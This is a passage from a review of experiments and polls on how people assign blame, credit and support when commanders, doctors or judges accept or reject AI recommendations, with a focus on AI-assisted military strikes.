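Participants who assign blame on a rating scale have no money at stake. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) used real money in a laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was another person for some participants and, for the rest, an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

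The participant whose payment was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They had to say in advance what they would do after a success and after a failure, both when the decision-maker had delegated the work and when the decision-maker had done it personally.

Decision-makers who could have delegated to the algorithm but did the work themselves and failed received 8.53 units on average. Those who delegated to the algorithm and got a failure received 12.96, a statistically significant difference. When they could delegate to another person instead, the averages were 7.29 for failing alone and 8.26 for a failure after delegating, and the difference was not significant. All four averages are positive, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. After a success, delegating to a person or to the algorithm made no significant difference.

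Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines helps people avoid punishment more than delegating to humans does. They found an effect with the machine and none with the human, but they do not report a test of whether the two effects differ. The gap between the effects is 3.46 units, or about 35 cents. Their published figures imply that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five. The experiment supports the claim that people are punished less for failing after delegating to a machine than for failing on their own, but it is only weak evidence that delegating to a machine reduces punishment more than delegating to a person.

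Kneer and Christen describe their results as consistent with this experiment, although General Smith got a higher rating for sending an AI. The apparent conflict comes from a difference in baseline. Feier and colleagues compared delegating to a machine with doing the job oneself, which is like comparing General Smith with Woods. On that comparison, both studies find that people judge the person who delegates less harshly.

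Feier's participants delegated the whole task and never saw the answer that counted, whereas a commander who approves a strike sees the recommendation and can refuse it. An excuse that works for someone who delegated the whole task may therefore not work for the commander.

### Advice that a person can reject

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied advice directly, using 100 real cases from Florida in which a program called COMPAS had scored defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending or missing court. They turned scores of 1 to 5 into advice to grant bail and higher scores into advice to deny it. In one experiment, 200 people judged AI and human advisers, and in another, 200 judged AI and human decision-makers.

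The participants rated eight kinds of responsibility. They blamed the AI about as much as a human who had done the same task, and were about as willing to make it compensate the victims. They gave humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty to protect the defendant's rights. They expected both human and AI advisers to justify their advice.

These ratings concern the adviser, not the judge it advised, but they also bear on the commander. If people blame an AI adviser as much as a human one, and if blame shifts between the parties as Meier and colleagues found, then either adviser should reduce the commander's blame by about the same amount. This inference is tentative because it combines two findings from different settings.

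Newer work examines approval. At a seminar in March 2026, Kneer was due to present data on different ways of keeping a human in control, according to Bauer (2026) in *Talk*. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymous conference abstract from the same year, reports two experiments on that question with 780 people. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly classes a patient as low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

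The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared a nurse who was in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, with no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the loop and on the loop, but far less responsible out of it (*d* above 1.39, a very large effect). They held the system responsible to effectively the same degree in all three conditions.

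People hardly seem to care whether the human approved an error or merely let it through. Blame depended on whether the nurse could have stopped the error. If the same holds for strikes, the fall in blame that Zwald and colleagues found may come mostly at the point where the operator loses the power to intervene, rather than gradually. Officers whom an army keeps in the loop would then remain open to blame.

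The second experiment, with 520 people, added Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing, which the system met in half of the versions. When the system did not meet them, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible (roughly *d* = 0.3 and 0.4, converted from the published figures). Their rating of the nurse's responsibility did not change.

So participants noticed that people higher up had supplied a bad system, but they did not blame the nurse any less for having to work with it. This is close to what Elish describes, and it is another case in which extra blame for one party did not reduce anyone else's. Whether it is unfair to the nurse depends on what the nurse could have noticed.

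Of all these experiments, the one with the nurse in the loop comes closest to a commander who accepts a recommendation, because an AI proposes something and a human authorises it. The setting is less similar, because the nurse works directly with the patient, more like an analyst or operator than a commander, and the error withholds care from someone the hospital was trying to save. General Smith is a wartime commander, but approved an attack on a factory, and the soldiers who died were not its target.

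### The missing comparison

None of these experiments keeps the strike and the commander's approval the same while changing only whether an AI system or a human analyst recommended the strike. Without that comparison, a high blame rating for a commander who trusted an AI is hard to interpret, because people might blame a commander just as much for trusting an analyst who made the same mistake.

An experiment could use the missile building as its story, with software putting it on the list in one version and an analyst doing so in another. The commander would have the same ten minutes and the same folder in both. In a third version, the commander would pick the building from the images without any recommendation. Comparing the software version with this third one would show the effect of a machine taking over the commander's own work, while comparing it with the analyst version would show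 the effect of a machine taking over a subordinate's.

The story would have to give the software and the analyst the same record of mistakes, as Feier and colleagues did with their algorithm, or participants will make their own assumptions about which is more reliable. A harder problem is that an analyst is an extra person to blame. One solution is for an analyst to pass on the recommendation in every version that includes a recommendation, so that only the source of the judgement changes. But an army that buys the software also loses the analyst, so it would be worth running the experiment both ways.

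Experiments that vary the machine's share in a decision should keep the amount of review fixed or vary it separately. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, assigned 300 adults to three stories about AI-assisted legal decisions that differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how much chance there was to intervene. Because all three factors changed together, any of them could have caused a difference in perceived responsibility between the stories.

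Kneer and Christen's results suggest that the commander would get more blame with the software than with the analyst, while Lima's and Meier's suggest no difference. Telling these possibilities apart takes a large sample if the true effect is small. An experiment would need about 40 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.65, the size of the effect on General Smith, and about 390 per version for a difference of 0.2. With 100 per version, as in Liu and Li's experiment, researchers would miss an effect of 0.2 about 70% of the time.

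## Experiments on blame for refusing a strike and credit for a successful one

In most of the experiments described so far, a person relied on a machine and somebody was harmed as a result. But a commander can also refuse a strike that the machine recommends. Suppose the missiles are still in the building, and the commander refuses because new drone footage shows a family living there. Two days later the enemy fires the missiles and kills forty people in a town. Anyone who reads the file will see that the software had found the missiles and that the commander overruled it.

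### A pilot who cancels a strike

The experiments on refusal that come closest to this case date from 2017 and are reported in *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz. Their story comes from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast could kill a child. Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI controls the missile and can either launch it and risk the child's life, or cancel the strike and risk the bombing.

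The first study had 720 participants, recruited online. Each read about one pilot, drone or AI that either launched a strike or cancelled it, then said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated the blame from 0 to 100. Overall, 22% thought the decision they read about was wrong. More people objected when the human pilot cancelled the strike (26%) than when the pilot launched it (15%). The reverse was true for the two machines taken together, where 20% objected to cancelling and 28% to launching.

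The blame ratings followed the same pattern. The extra blame for cancelling rather than launching was about 14 points greater for the pilot than for the machines (*d* = 0.22). Compared with the machines, the pilot got more blame for cancelling (*d* = 0.28) and a little less for launching (*d* = 0.16). These effects are small, but the 14-point difference had a parallel in a second study, which had 549 participants and compared the pilot only with the AI. The difference there was about 19 points, also a small effect (*d* = 0.26).

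One possible explanation is that people think a human has a stronger duty to strike than a machine does. The second and third studies tested this by asking participants what the pilot or machine should do before telling them what it had done. Support for launching was similar for all three, at 83% for the pilot, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone.

Malle and colleagues think the difference lies in how people justify the decision. A pilot who launches the strike has done what superiors in the chain of command approved, which partly excuses the pilot if the child dies. A pilot who cancels it has gone against them. People seem less inclined to see a machine as part of that hierarchy, so they neither excuse it for launching nor blame it more for cancelling. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) puts more weight on people's ability to imagine themselves in the pilot's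 position and see reasons for the decision, which they can't do with a machine.

### When the pilot has the authority to decide

If the chain of command explains the blame, a pilot who is free to decide should be blamed less for cancelling. The third study, with 556 people, included a pilot who checked with the commanders and received full authority over the decision. People blamed the pilot without this authority over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, while the difference for the pilot with full authority was 8.5 points.

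That is a large drop, but the evidence for it is weak. Chance alone would produce a change at least that big about 7% of the time, and the effect is small (*d* of about 0.17). However, the explanation also fits the drone's ratings. They came closer to the pilot's when the researchers stopped calling the drone "autonomous" after the first mention, perhaps because it then seemed more like part of the unit.

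An authorising commander already has the authority that this pilot had to ask for. A recommendation from Maven is also not an order, so a commander who rejects it disobeys nobody. Both points suggest that people would blame a commander less for refusing than they blamed the ordinary pilot. But a commander who approves the strike can't use the excuse that somebody else had already approved it. Malle and colleagues report only the difference in blame between cancelling and launching for each of the two pilots, so authority may have lowered the blame for cancelling, raised the blame for launching, or both.

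Real commanders fall somewhere between the two pilots. Their superiors set the priorities and may ask why a target on the list has not been destroyed.

The remaining 8.5 points probably reflect the story, in which most people wanted the strike. The targets were certainly terrorists, and an attack was close. If the commander had a Lavender score instead of that certainty, far fewer people might want a strike, and refusing might attract no extra blame. People also don't object to every kind of disobedience. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) reviews research in which they accepted that a nurse, human or robot, could disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy.

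The bigger limitation is that nobody in these studies gets advice from an AI. The machine either makes the decision or is absent.

### Participants who would not judge a machine

Many participants rejected the idea that a machine can make a moral decision. The researchers searched participants' explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" and excluded anyone who had written one. This removed 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. *AI in the Sky* (2019), the enlarged version of the paper, instead reports the share who were comfortable making moral judgements, which was 72% for the AI and 51% for the drone.

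Most of the excluded people gave the machine little or no blame, whichever choice it made. Malle and colleagues point out that including them would therefore lower the machines' blame for both choices and leave the difference between cancelling and launching much the same. Among the people who were kept, all of them willing to blame a machine, the pilot got less blame than the machines for launching. But with everyone included, the pilot might well get more blame than the machines for both choices.

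The exclusions also weaken the random assignment. The researchers dropped about half of the people who read about the drone but had no reason to drop anyone who read about the pilot. If people who readily blame a drone are harsher judges in general, part of the difference between the pilot and the drone comes from who was left in each group. These problems don't affect the comparison between the ordinary pilot and the one with full authority, which matters most for a commander.

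### Doctors who reject a machine's advice

Medicine has better evidence on how people judge someone who accepts or rejects an AI system's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of US adults to think like jurors. In the scenario, a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning less liability. The final sample was the 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks.

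In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults. The table gives the average ratings by the year each team collected its data.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended it (2020) | AI recommended the other dose (2020) | AI recommended it (2023) | AI recommended the other dose (2023) |
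|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was therefore rated lower than one who gave a nonstandard dose on its advice. By 2023 the two effects were 0.42 and 0.29 points, and the difference between those two doctors' ratings was no longer statistically significant. People may have become less impressed by AI advice, though the wording of the question also changed slightly.

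Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than the American public, but they too rated a doctor who rejected standard advice below one who accepted it (5.31 against 6.03).

Like the commander, the doctor has the authority to decide and disobeys no one by saying no. People still rated the doctor lower for rejecting the AI's advice, so the chain of command can't be the whole reason they blame refusal. They seem to treat the advice as a second opinion, which makes a bad outcome easier to excuse if the doctor followed it and harder if the doctor didn't.

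The medical case differs from a refused strike in other ways. A doctor who rejects the AI's advice causes harm by giving a different treatment, whereas a commander who refuses a strike does nothing and the enemy does the killing. The AI in the story also had regulatory approval, and the hospital used it routinely. The jurors always knew that something had gone wrong, but many mistaken refusals of a strike will never come to light.

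Blame also depends on how the doctor reached the decision. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study in which mock jurors judged a hypothetical malpractice case. A radiologist misread a scan and the patient suffered brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had first read it independently and then again with the AI's feedback, although the error and the injury were the same. A commander who studied the footage before seeing the software's recommendation might also be blamed less.

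Jurors also respond to error rates. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes earlier work by some of the same researchers in which a radiologist and an AI both missed a brain bleed. Half the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. By the same logic, an officer who refused to act on a Lavender score would have a better defence if people knew about its reported error rate of 10%.

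### Whether the adviser is a machine or a person

None of the medical studies compares the AI with a human adviser. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, made that comparison using a scenario in which a judge puts a repeat drunk driver on probation and the driver then kills a pedestrian. In different versions, the judge decided alone, or followed or went against advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

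The researchers expected people to blame the judge less for agreeing with the algorithm and more for overruling it. In the first study, 2,765 people blamed the judge slightly more in both cases than for deciding alone. The increase was about 9 points for agreeing and 6 for disagreeing, on a scale converted to 0–100. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer made no significant difference. In a second study, with 1,423 people, neither increase was significant.

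Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up the job of judging. Others objected when the judge overruled the algorithm. In that case, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about a third more than those who trusted them least. These opposite reactions could cancel out in the average.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, made the same comparison with real money. People could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 people then judged them and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point spent took three from the person punished.

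The judges spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice, 4.34 if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 if the person had ignored generous advice. Punishment was practically the same whether a human or the AI had written the advice, but people held those who followed selfish advice more responsible when it came from the AI.

These two experiments compare human and machine advisers in non-military settings, a comparison the strike experiments don't make. Neither finds that the source of the advice changes the blame or the punishment. That favours the prediction drawn earlier from Lima and Meier over the one drawn from Kneer and Christen, and suggests that a commander would get about as much blame for trusting Maven as for trusting an analyst.

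The studies disagree about refusal, however. Leib and colleagues found that ignoring advice cost people money, while Ozer and colleagues found no clear difference between following and overruling it. This may be because Ozer and colleagues asked about a judge, and people expect judges to decide for themselves. Participants who commented on the case often made that point. People may penalise a commander very little for overruling the software if they think of commanders as they think of judges, but rather more if they think of them as they think of doctors.

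### Who gets the credit

No known experiment has tested credit for a successful AI-assisted strike. The nearest evidence comes from a study of bail decisions, in which Lima and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from −3 to 3, that a human or an AI deserved praise when a case turned out well. People praised human decision-makers considerably more than AI ones, although they blamed the two about equally. There was no such difference in praise when the human or the AI had only given advice. Average agreement that either deserved praise was close to zero throughout.

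Participants didn't say how much praise the judge deserved for taking the advice, or whether the program's developers deserved any. But the result suggests that people would give Maven about as much credit for a good recommendation as they would give an analyst. If so, replacing the analyst with software should not change the commander's credit much.

The delegation experiment by Feier and colleagues, which used real money, also provides a little evidence. People who handed the task to an algorithm were blamed less for failure, with no clear loss of credit for success, though the experiment was small and could have missed a modest loss.

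*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on experiments with 5,904 people, reports that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. People may assign credit differently, and nobody seems to have tested this for strikes. If credit does move the same way, senior officers who replaced their staff with software would get more of it when things went well.

A simple test would reuse the missile building. The strike would destroy the missiles and harm nobody else, and participants would rate the commander, the analyst, the software and the company that built it on separate scales. A version in which the commander correctly refuses would also be worth adding. This may be the hardest kind of success to get credit for, because the family survives and nothing happens.

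### How blame and credit could affect the decision

Suppose a commander cares only about reputation, and *p* is the probability that a recommended target is genuine. Approving a strike on a false target brings blame *A*, and refusing a strike on a genuine one brings blame *R*. The expected blame is (1 − *p*)*A* for approving and *pR* for refusing, so approving brings less expected blame whenever *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *R*). If the two mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%.

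Advice can change that threshold. Leib's punishments, 4.34 for a mistake made on advice and 6.12 for one made against it, can substitute for the missing military figures. The threshold then becomes 4.34 / (4.34 + 6.12), or about 41%. When the software recommends a strike, this commander would expect less punishment for approving it than for refusing it, even if the target is somewhat more likely to be false than genuine. If following and overruling advice bring the same blame, as Ozer's results roughly suggest, the threshold stays near 50%.

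Whether anybody discovers the mistake matters at least as much. A strike on the wrong house leaves bodies, but if the commander spares a real missile store, the enemy may move the missiles and nobody will ever connect them with the decision. If only half of mistaken refusals are discovered, the expected blame for refusing halves and the threshold rises to about 59%, which gives the commander a reason to refuse.

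Credit also affects the threshold. If all mistakes come to light and a successful strike earns the commander credit worth 2 points on the same scale, the threshold falls from 41% to about 35%. If people credit the software instead, the threshold returns to 41%. Credit for correct refusals would raise the threshold, but only if someone notices that the refusal was correct.

The numbers are only illustrative, because they come from a game about money and charity. People surely don't regard killing a family and failing to prevent an attack as equally bad. A commander also cares about what happens to the family and the town, and about what both superiors and the public think.

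Superiors can change these incentives directly. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and how officers are evaluated determine whether commanders treat judgement as an obligation or as friction. An army that rates its officers on how many targets they approve penalises every refusal, including the correct ones. One remedy comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, supports the advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, giving reasons other than that the system produced it. If commanders had to do the same for both approvals and refusals, approving a strike without examining the recommendation would no longer be the easier choice.

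## Surveys and experiments on public support for AI-assisted strikes

Researchers have studied support for military AI far more than blame for the people who use it. The surveys and experiments below mostly measure approval of a strike, a weapon or a policy, usually before anything has gone wrong. Hardly any measure how people judge the commander afterwards.

People like weapons less as they become more autonomous, but Zwald and colleagues found that people also blamed a drone's operator less as the drone became more autonomous. The operator of an unpopular weapon could therefore receive little blame, perhaps because people direct their anger at whoever bought it.

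Support is still a useful clue to blame, because blame in the path model starts from a broken norm. If people withdraw support from a strike because it might hit the wrong building, they probably think there is a norm against taking that risk, and they may blame a commander who took it. Facts that change support a lot are therefore worth testing in a blame experiment.

### Six uses of AI in nine countries

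The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the paper in early 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

Three of the uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involved killing. Jungherr and colleagues call the first lethal decision support, in which AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes. In the version with a human in the loop, AI uses real-time data to suggest attack options during combat. In the fully autonomous version, a defence system detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.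 The table gives the average ratings for the three lethal uses.

| Country | Identifies targets for future air strikes | Suggests attack options during combat | Destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
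| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

Averaged over the nine countries, the ratings are 5.05 for AI that finds targets, 4.92 for AI that suggests attacks and 4.51 for AI that kills by itself. Only the British rating of AI that kills by itself falls below 4, the midpoint of the scale. People distinguish only slightly between the first two uses and rather more between the last two, where the gap in the United States is 0.52 points (*d* of roughly 0.3).

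Software such as Maven does the first two jobs, so their ratings are the most relevant to an authorising commander. But neither description mentions the commander. Respondents had to assume that somebody would consider the targets or choose between the options, and they were free to imagine how careful that review would be. The two descriptions also differ in timing, since the first resembles deliberate targeting and the second dynamic targeting. The slightly lower rating for the second may reflect unease about haste.

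The survey might have found a larger gap between AI that makes suggestions and AI that kills if it had described a different autonomous system. The one it describes is defensive and attacks only enemy units, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition on principle. None of the six descriptions mentions civilians or mistakes. The averages also exclude respondents who said they couldn't judge, about a fifth of those in the United States for each lethal use.

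Respondents were much firmer about the general principle. Americans agreed, at an average of 6.05 out of 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and the British average was 6.13. The same Americans gave the autonomous defence system 4.31, on the approving side of the scale. Many people seem to hold the principle but accept an exception when asked about a particular system that shoots at enemy soldiers.

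Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, measured with questions about areas such as economic growth and government planning. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Opposition to lethal autonomy on principle was almost unrelated to overall support (−0.01), although it did predict lower ratings for the autonomous system.

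People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful and want their own side to have it. Alternatively, people who rate the risks highly may just think AI is important.

These correlations don't prove that liking AI makes people accept its use in war. But they raise the possibility that citizens' opinions of consumer chatbots will influence how they judge a commander who relied on Maven.

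### Polls on who should make the final decision

American polls find strong support for keeping a human in charge. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation commissioned during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Of 1,976 adults, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Only 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them.

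The polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,200 people similar questions on 6–8 March, about a week into the war with Iran, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 72% or 73%, depending on the wording, supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system could use lethal force. Only 13% opposed the requirement, but 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. So some respondents must have accepted autonomous killing in one answer without opposing a rule against it in another. Many had probably not thought about the subject before. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, which was then in the news.

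Older polls found clear opposition to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that in December 2020, 62% of people surveyed in 28 countries opposed them and 21% supported them. The survey asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a class, without describing a situation, which may explain why its results look inconsistent with the ratings that Jungherr and colleagues collected. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) points out that someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so answers to a general question can't show which objection a person holds.

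A strike that a commander approves on Maven's recommendation meets, at least formally, the requirement of the 79% who want a human to make the final decision. Neither poll covered how long that person should spend on the decision or whether they should see the evidence. Respondents who support human approval may be picturing an officer who studies the images for an hour, and might not accept a decision made in 20 seconds.

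People who tell pollsters that a human should have the final say presumably expect that human to catch the machine's mistakes. They might therefore judge a commander who approved a target list without reading it more harshly than would people who don't mind machines deciding. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would take only one extra question in a blame experiment.

### Polls after the Minab strike

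Pollsters have asked Americans about a real case, the 2026 strike on the girls' school in Minab. *Americans Turn Against Iran War As Support Collapses* (Fric, 2026) reports YouGov polling from March in which 46% of Americans thought the United States had caused the strike and 17% thought it had not. About 70% of Democrats, 48% of independents and a fifth of Republicans held the United States responsible. An initial military inquiry had already found that US forces were probably responsible (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*).

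This question is only about which country fired the missile, yet Americans still divided by party. They would probably divide similarly over blaming an individual officer, because people who don't believe their country fired it have no reason to ask which of its commanders was careless.

Other polls also cover only the blame people assign to countries. In the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026), 30% said the United States was most responsible for the war and 28% said Iran. No known poll has measured whether people most blame the commander, the intelligence staff, the software or the government for Minab. Few people could have given an informed answer about the software in March, because reports that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike came out only in September, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed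 123 Children* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

The strike may have reduced support for the war as a whole. Napolitan News Service's *Disapproval Spikes on Iran After Findings of Iranian School Bombing* (2026) reports that disapproval of the attacks on Iran rose 5 points to 55% in the two days after the initial finding. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a 5-point rise would barely be statistically significant if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, and other events in the war during those two days could have caused it.

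### The risk of hitting the wrong target

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf and colleagues gave 999 US citizens a story in which a commander in a UN-mandated counterinsurgency operation has to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one to kill the insurgents. The story had five versions, which differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in who would be responsible for civilian deaths. Participants then said which drone they preferred.

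At first, people strongly preferred the remote-controlled drone, but many switched to the autonomous drone when they learned it was even slightly less likely to pick the wrong target. This is a little surprising, since psychologists have found that people forgive human errors more easily than machine errors. The switch suggests that much of the initial dislike of the autonomous drone came from assuming it would make more mistakes.

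The participants chose between two drones for an attack that would go ahead either way. Their answers show which drone they preferred, and anyone who thought the attack was wrong still had to pick one.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal* (2026), repeated the test of risk in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three.

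Both experiments concern autonomous weapons, but the result should apply at least as well to software that only recommends targets, because the objection to machines making the decision is weaker there. A person who reasons like these participants would compare Lavender's reported error rate of about 10% with how often intelligence officers put the wrong name on a list when they worked without it. The software could gain support if the officers were wrong 15% of the time, and would lose support if they were wrong 5% of the time.

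A commander's blame might depend on the same comparison. One who chose the more accurate method has a good reason for that choice, even if the strike killed the wrong people. But people may care less about the method's error rate than about whether the commander could have spotted this particular error, for instance by seeing a family on new drone footage.

### The enemy and the people nearby

In their four-country experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They suspected that earlier studies had overstated support for autonomous weapons by using terrorists as targets. The change of enemy made no significant difference, though this doesn't rule out a small effect. Both enemies were threatening, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an attack on an enemy they saw as harmless or in the right.

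*Is Morality a Convenience?*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a survey experiment on whether Americans who feel more threatened judge moral responsibility for civilian deaths in AI-enabled warfare differently. Its public summary gives no results. The results would be especially useful because the experiment measures judgements of responsibility, which are closer to blame than support is.

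Public support depends more clearly on the kind of target than on the kind of enemy. In May 2026 the Institute for Global Affairs found that 55% of Americans thought it would be morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. An AI system could easily recommend striking a power station that mostly serves civilians because it also supplies the enemy's headquarters. If a commander approved that strike, most of the public would already object to the target before considering how carefully the staff had checked it.

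Support for a strike also depends on what people know about the bystanders. Danielson et al. (2024) asked participants whether they would endorse a bombing that would also kill a bystander. More than twice as many endorsed it when they didn't know who the bystander was as when they knew it was an innocent civilian. The pattern held for both a fictional war and modern conflicts in the Middle East. They conclude that people often assume unidentified bystanders are guilty. British participants endorsed the bombing less than Americans did, because fewer of them believed in total war, the view that armies need not distinguish between military and civilian targets.

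That experiment did not involve AI, but it is relevant to a system like Lavender, which can identify a suspect without establishing who else is in the house. If the public gives a strike the benefit of the doubt when its victims are unidentified, such a strike will be more popular than one whose victims' names and occupations are known. An army that cared only about public support would then have a reason not to find out who else was in the house.

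People who would have endorsed the bombing in advance might later blame the commander for not knowing that a family lived in the building, if the commander could have found out but didn't ask. An experiment could test this by telling participants after the strike who the victims were.

### Expected deaths and the chance of success

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested how people weigh civilian deaths against military success. They ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a case at random at the same time so that researchers can work out how much each one matters. In January 2023, 1,046 US adults judged military strikes that differed in expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon.

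The Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that expected casualties had the largest effect on support. Effectiveness also mattered, but participants preferred strikes with fewer casualties even if those strikes were less likely to succeed. The type of weapon had a separate effect. Participants liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes and cluster munitions, and then chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often chose a weapon they liked even when one they disliked would have been more effective or killed fewer people.

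In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, Allison and colleagues say they think people use the type of weapon as a shortcut, with each type carrying associations with things like control and harm to civilians. They did not test AI as a type. Most AI-assisted strikes use conventional weapons, so people may treat them as conventional strikes. Or they may put strikes recommended by AI in a separate category and rate them lower, whatever the expected casualties. An experiment could test this by adding the source of the recommendation as a fourth feature.

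Commanders also see an estimate of civilian harm before they approve a strike, so this experiment puts citizens in a position rather like theirs. A commander who approves a strike with a high estimate can expect less public support even if the strike succeeds. The effect on support is less clear when the estimate is wrong, for example if the staff expected no civilian deaths at the missile building and the public learned only afterwards that there were four.

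Participants also judged strikes one at a time, while AI mostly changes the number of strikes. If each strike on a list is expected to kill one civilian, many people might accept any one of them for an important target. But a commander who approves a thousand of these strikes has accepted about a thousand civilian deaths, and the experiment provides no evidence of how many people would support that.

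For his dissertation at Cornell University, Stephen Roblin ran six survey experiments, two of them on nationally representative samples, according to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* Civilian deaths in the experiments were accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support for using force was lower when deaths were foreseeable than when they were accidental, and lowest when they were intentional. People still cared about civilians when a strike was militarily effective, but effectiveness changed how strongly they reacted.

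Roblin tested three established views of how the American public judges strikes. The first is that people have absorbed the laws of war and apply them. The second is that they care mainly about winning and about their own troops. The third is that they give less weight to foreigners because foreigners are outside their group. Roblin argues instead that people apply the same moral intuitions about harming bystanders that they would use outside war. If so, a government that defends a strike as lawful may not address most people's concerns.

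This finding applies to blame more easily than the other findings on support, because intention matters in the path model too. It is less clear whether an AI error counts as foreseeable or accidental. A known error rate makes mistakes foreseeable as a group, but each one looks like an accident when considered alone. Readers will probably see one family's deaths as an accident if a newspaper reports only those deaths, but reporting the error rate as well will make them look foreseeable, and support should fall.

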